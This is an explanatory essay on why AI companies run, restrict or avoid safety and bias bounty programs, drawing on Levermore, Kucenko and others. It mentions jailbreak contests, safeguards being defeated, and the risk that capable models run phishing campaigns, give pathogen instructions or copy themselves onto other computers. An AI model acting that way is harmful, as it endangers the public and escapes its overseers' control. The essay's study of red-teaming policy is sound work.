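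OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that bounties can still work despite AI-generated reports. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, a month after Google's pause, though Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present the new policy as a response to AI-generated reports. OpenAI's bonus for reproducible demonstrations should speed up triage, but it may not discourage AI-generated reports for long, because Stenberg says that AI tools now often produce good demonstrations with a prompt or two.

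A company starting a bias bounty today has more reason to restrict it than Twitter had in 2021. An AI tool can write a long account of a supposed harm, with code and statistics, that someone then has to check. Jailbreak contests are easier to protect from false reports because software can test an attack against a fixed list of questions. Kucenko and colleagues warn that stricter entry requirements could exclude people who can't code but notice biases that others miss.

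### Publicity and legal exposure

A company that pays for proof of bias creates a record that it knew about the problem. If it then kept using a biased hiring tool, a rejected applicant who sued might be able to obtain the bounty report as evidence.

Kucenko and colleagues summarize similar concerns from Lance Eliot, an AI scientist who wrote about bias bounties in 2022. Announcing a bounty might look like an admission of bias, and the findings might harm the company's reputation. A bounty hunter with an embarrassing result could press for a larger payment. In the worst case, the company might have to withdraw the system or rebuild it from new data.

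These concerns are compatible with the argument that weak regulators give companies little reason to look for bias. A company can face almost no penalty for bias that nobody has documented and still avoid looking for it because a journalist or lawyer could use a written report.

Levermore expected safety bounties to get worse press than security bounties because AI failures are more likely than security flaws to harm the public rather than only the company. The Rethink Priorities report suggested gentler names such as "feedback contest," which OpenAI had already used.

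Many programs fit this explanation. Twitter opened up a tool it was already withdrawing. The companies at DEF CON took part on terms that kept their names out of the published conversations, and OpenAI's biology testers sign non-disclosure agreements. But the companies could have had other reasons for each choice, and Eliot was an outside commentator, so the evidence about the companies' motives is indirect.

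Companies have also accepted a good deal of bad publicity. Anthropic announced that a participating team had found a universal jailbreak in its public demonstration. OpenAI disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, and Google helped fund the Arena after one of its models came last there. Embarrassment alone therefore seems unlikely to stop these companies from running a bias bounty. Liability for discrimination might worry them more, but none of them has said so publicly.

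Fear of publicity can even be a reason to start a bounty, because users who are paid to report problems might take them to the company instead of the press, as the 2020 proposal conjectured. Levermore saw this loss of publicity as one of the main risks of safety bounties. One person Levermore consulted thought the public failures of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 had done little harm and had led policymakers to ask safety researchers about longer-term dangers. A confidential bounty might have kept some of those failures out of the news.

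### The danger of the findings

The Rethink Priorities report concluded that safety bounties were worth trying in 2023 but might become harmful as models grew more capable.

Levermore starts from the fact that bounty hunters have to produce a dangerous behavior to prove that it is possible. A weak model may produce an offensive answer or advice that is already available elsewhere, but a stronger one may run a successful phishing campaign, give instructions for making a pathogen, or copy itself onto other computers. Professional evaluators had tested in a controlled environment whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but a member of the public might try it on the open internet.

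Problems with AI systems are also harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, so a dangerous method could remain useful for longer after someone found it. Levermore expected one of the main benefits, training and identifying new testers, to shrink over time, so the harm could eventually outweigh the benefits.

Levermore thought it possible but unlikely that the risk would become that high, depending on progress in securing AI systems. The report recommended that organizers review every year how much access to give testers and whether public testing was still safe, and that they stop the testing if it became too dangerous.

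Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, disagreed with part of this when Levermore interviewed him. He argued that if a model can help with something dangerous, well-resourced criminals will probably find out anyway, and a bounty makes it more likely that well-intentioned people find out first. He also said that people who learn ethical hacking very rarely turn to crime. His argument is persuasive for flaws a company can fix quickly, but less so for jailbreaks.

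Later events support part of each position. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that testing capable models can cause real harm, as Levermore feared. But no bounty hunter was involved, and the harm occurred even though the test was internal. Gray Swan still runs public contests on agents.

The danger could explain the secrecy of the biology bounties and OpenAI's vetting of testers. It doesn't explain the absence of bias bounties, since most bias findings are safe to publish. It is also a poor explanation for the exclusions of 2023, when models were less capable and OpenAI and Google gave other reasons. Anthropic let anyone try to get chemical weapons answers in its public demonstration, and its stated reason for starting with invitations in 2024 was practical. Danger's role in these documented restrictions is largely inferred.

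### Alternatives to a bounty

To find out how its model fails, a company can have its own staff test it, hire contractors or give a government institute access. These testers usually know more about the system than bounty hunters do, and they often get better access, as OpenAI's contractors did for GPT-5.6.

Outside evaluators can also work at the company. The Rethink Priorities report describes a secure room where evaluators examine the inner workings of a model but can't copy its weights. These evaluators could look for the cause of a biased decision, which Twitter's entrants could not easily do.

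Some direct evidence suggests that OpenAI found internal red teaming and independent auditing more useful than bounties. A researcher told Levermore that the ChatGPT Feedback Contest had produced fewer valuable examples than those methods. OpenAI had spent 10 to 100 times as much time on outside red teaming and auditing of GPT-4 as on the contest. The comparison isn't quite fair to bounties, since the contest had design faults and a small budget, but it may have influenced what OpenAI did next.

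The alternatives to safety bounties better explain why companies spend little on them than why a company might run none, since Anthropic and OpenAI use all of these alternatives and still pay for universal jailbreaks. One person Levermore consulted said they would run more bounties at AI companies if they had the capacity, so a shortage of staff may also have mattered.

Bounties also have advantages that paid staff can't easily provide. Gleave told Levermore that one of the biggest was avoiding the conflict of interest that arises when people test their employer's product. Outsiders may also look in different places. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), cited by Levermore, counted 31 rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser that Google had considered clever or novel. One outsider's attack led Google to review a whole part of the browser, where it found several more vulnerabilities.

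The usual alternatives to bounties are weaker for bias. Companies rely on benchmarks and on documents describing their models and data, and Kucenko and colleagues point out that these methods rarely require contact with the people a system affects. Twitter's entrants found harms that the company's own careful study had missed. If companies considered only what their existing methods miss, they would have more reason to pay the public for bias reports than for many kinds of jailbreak.

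AI tools such as OpenAI's GPT-Red may now be replacing some outside testers. Paying people makes more sense for problems the tools miss, including unfair treatment that only the people affected would recognize.
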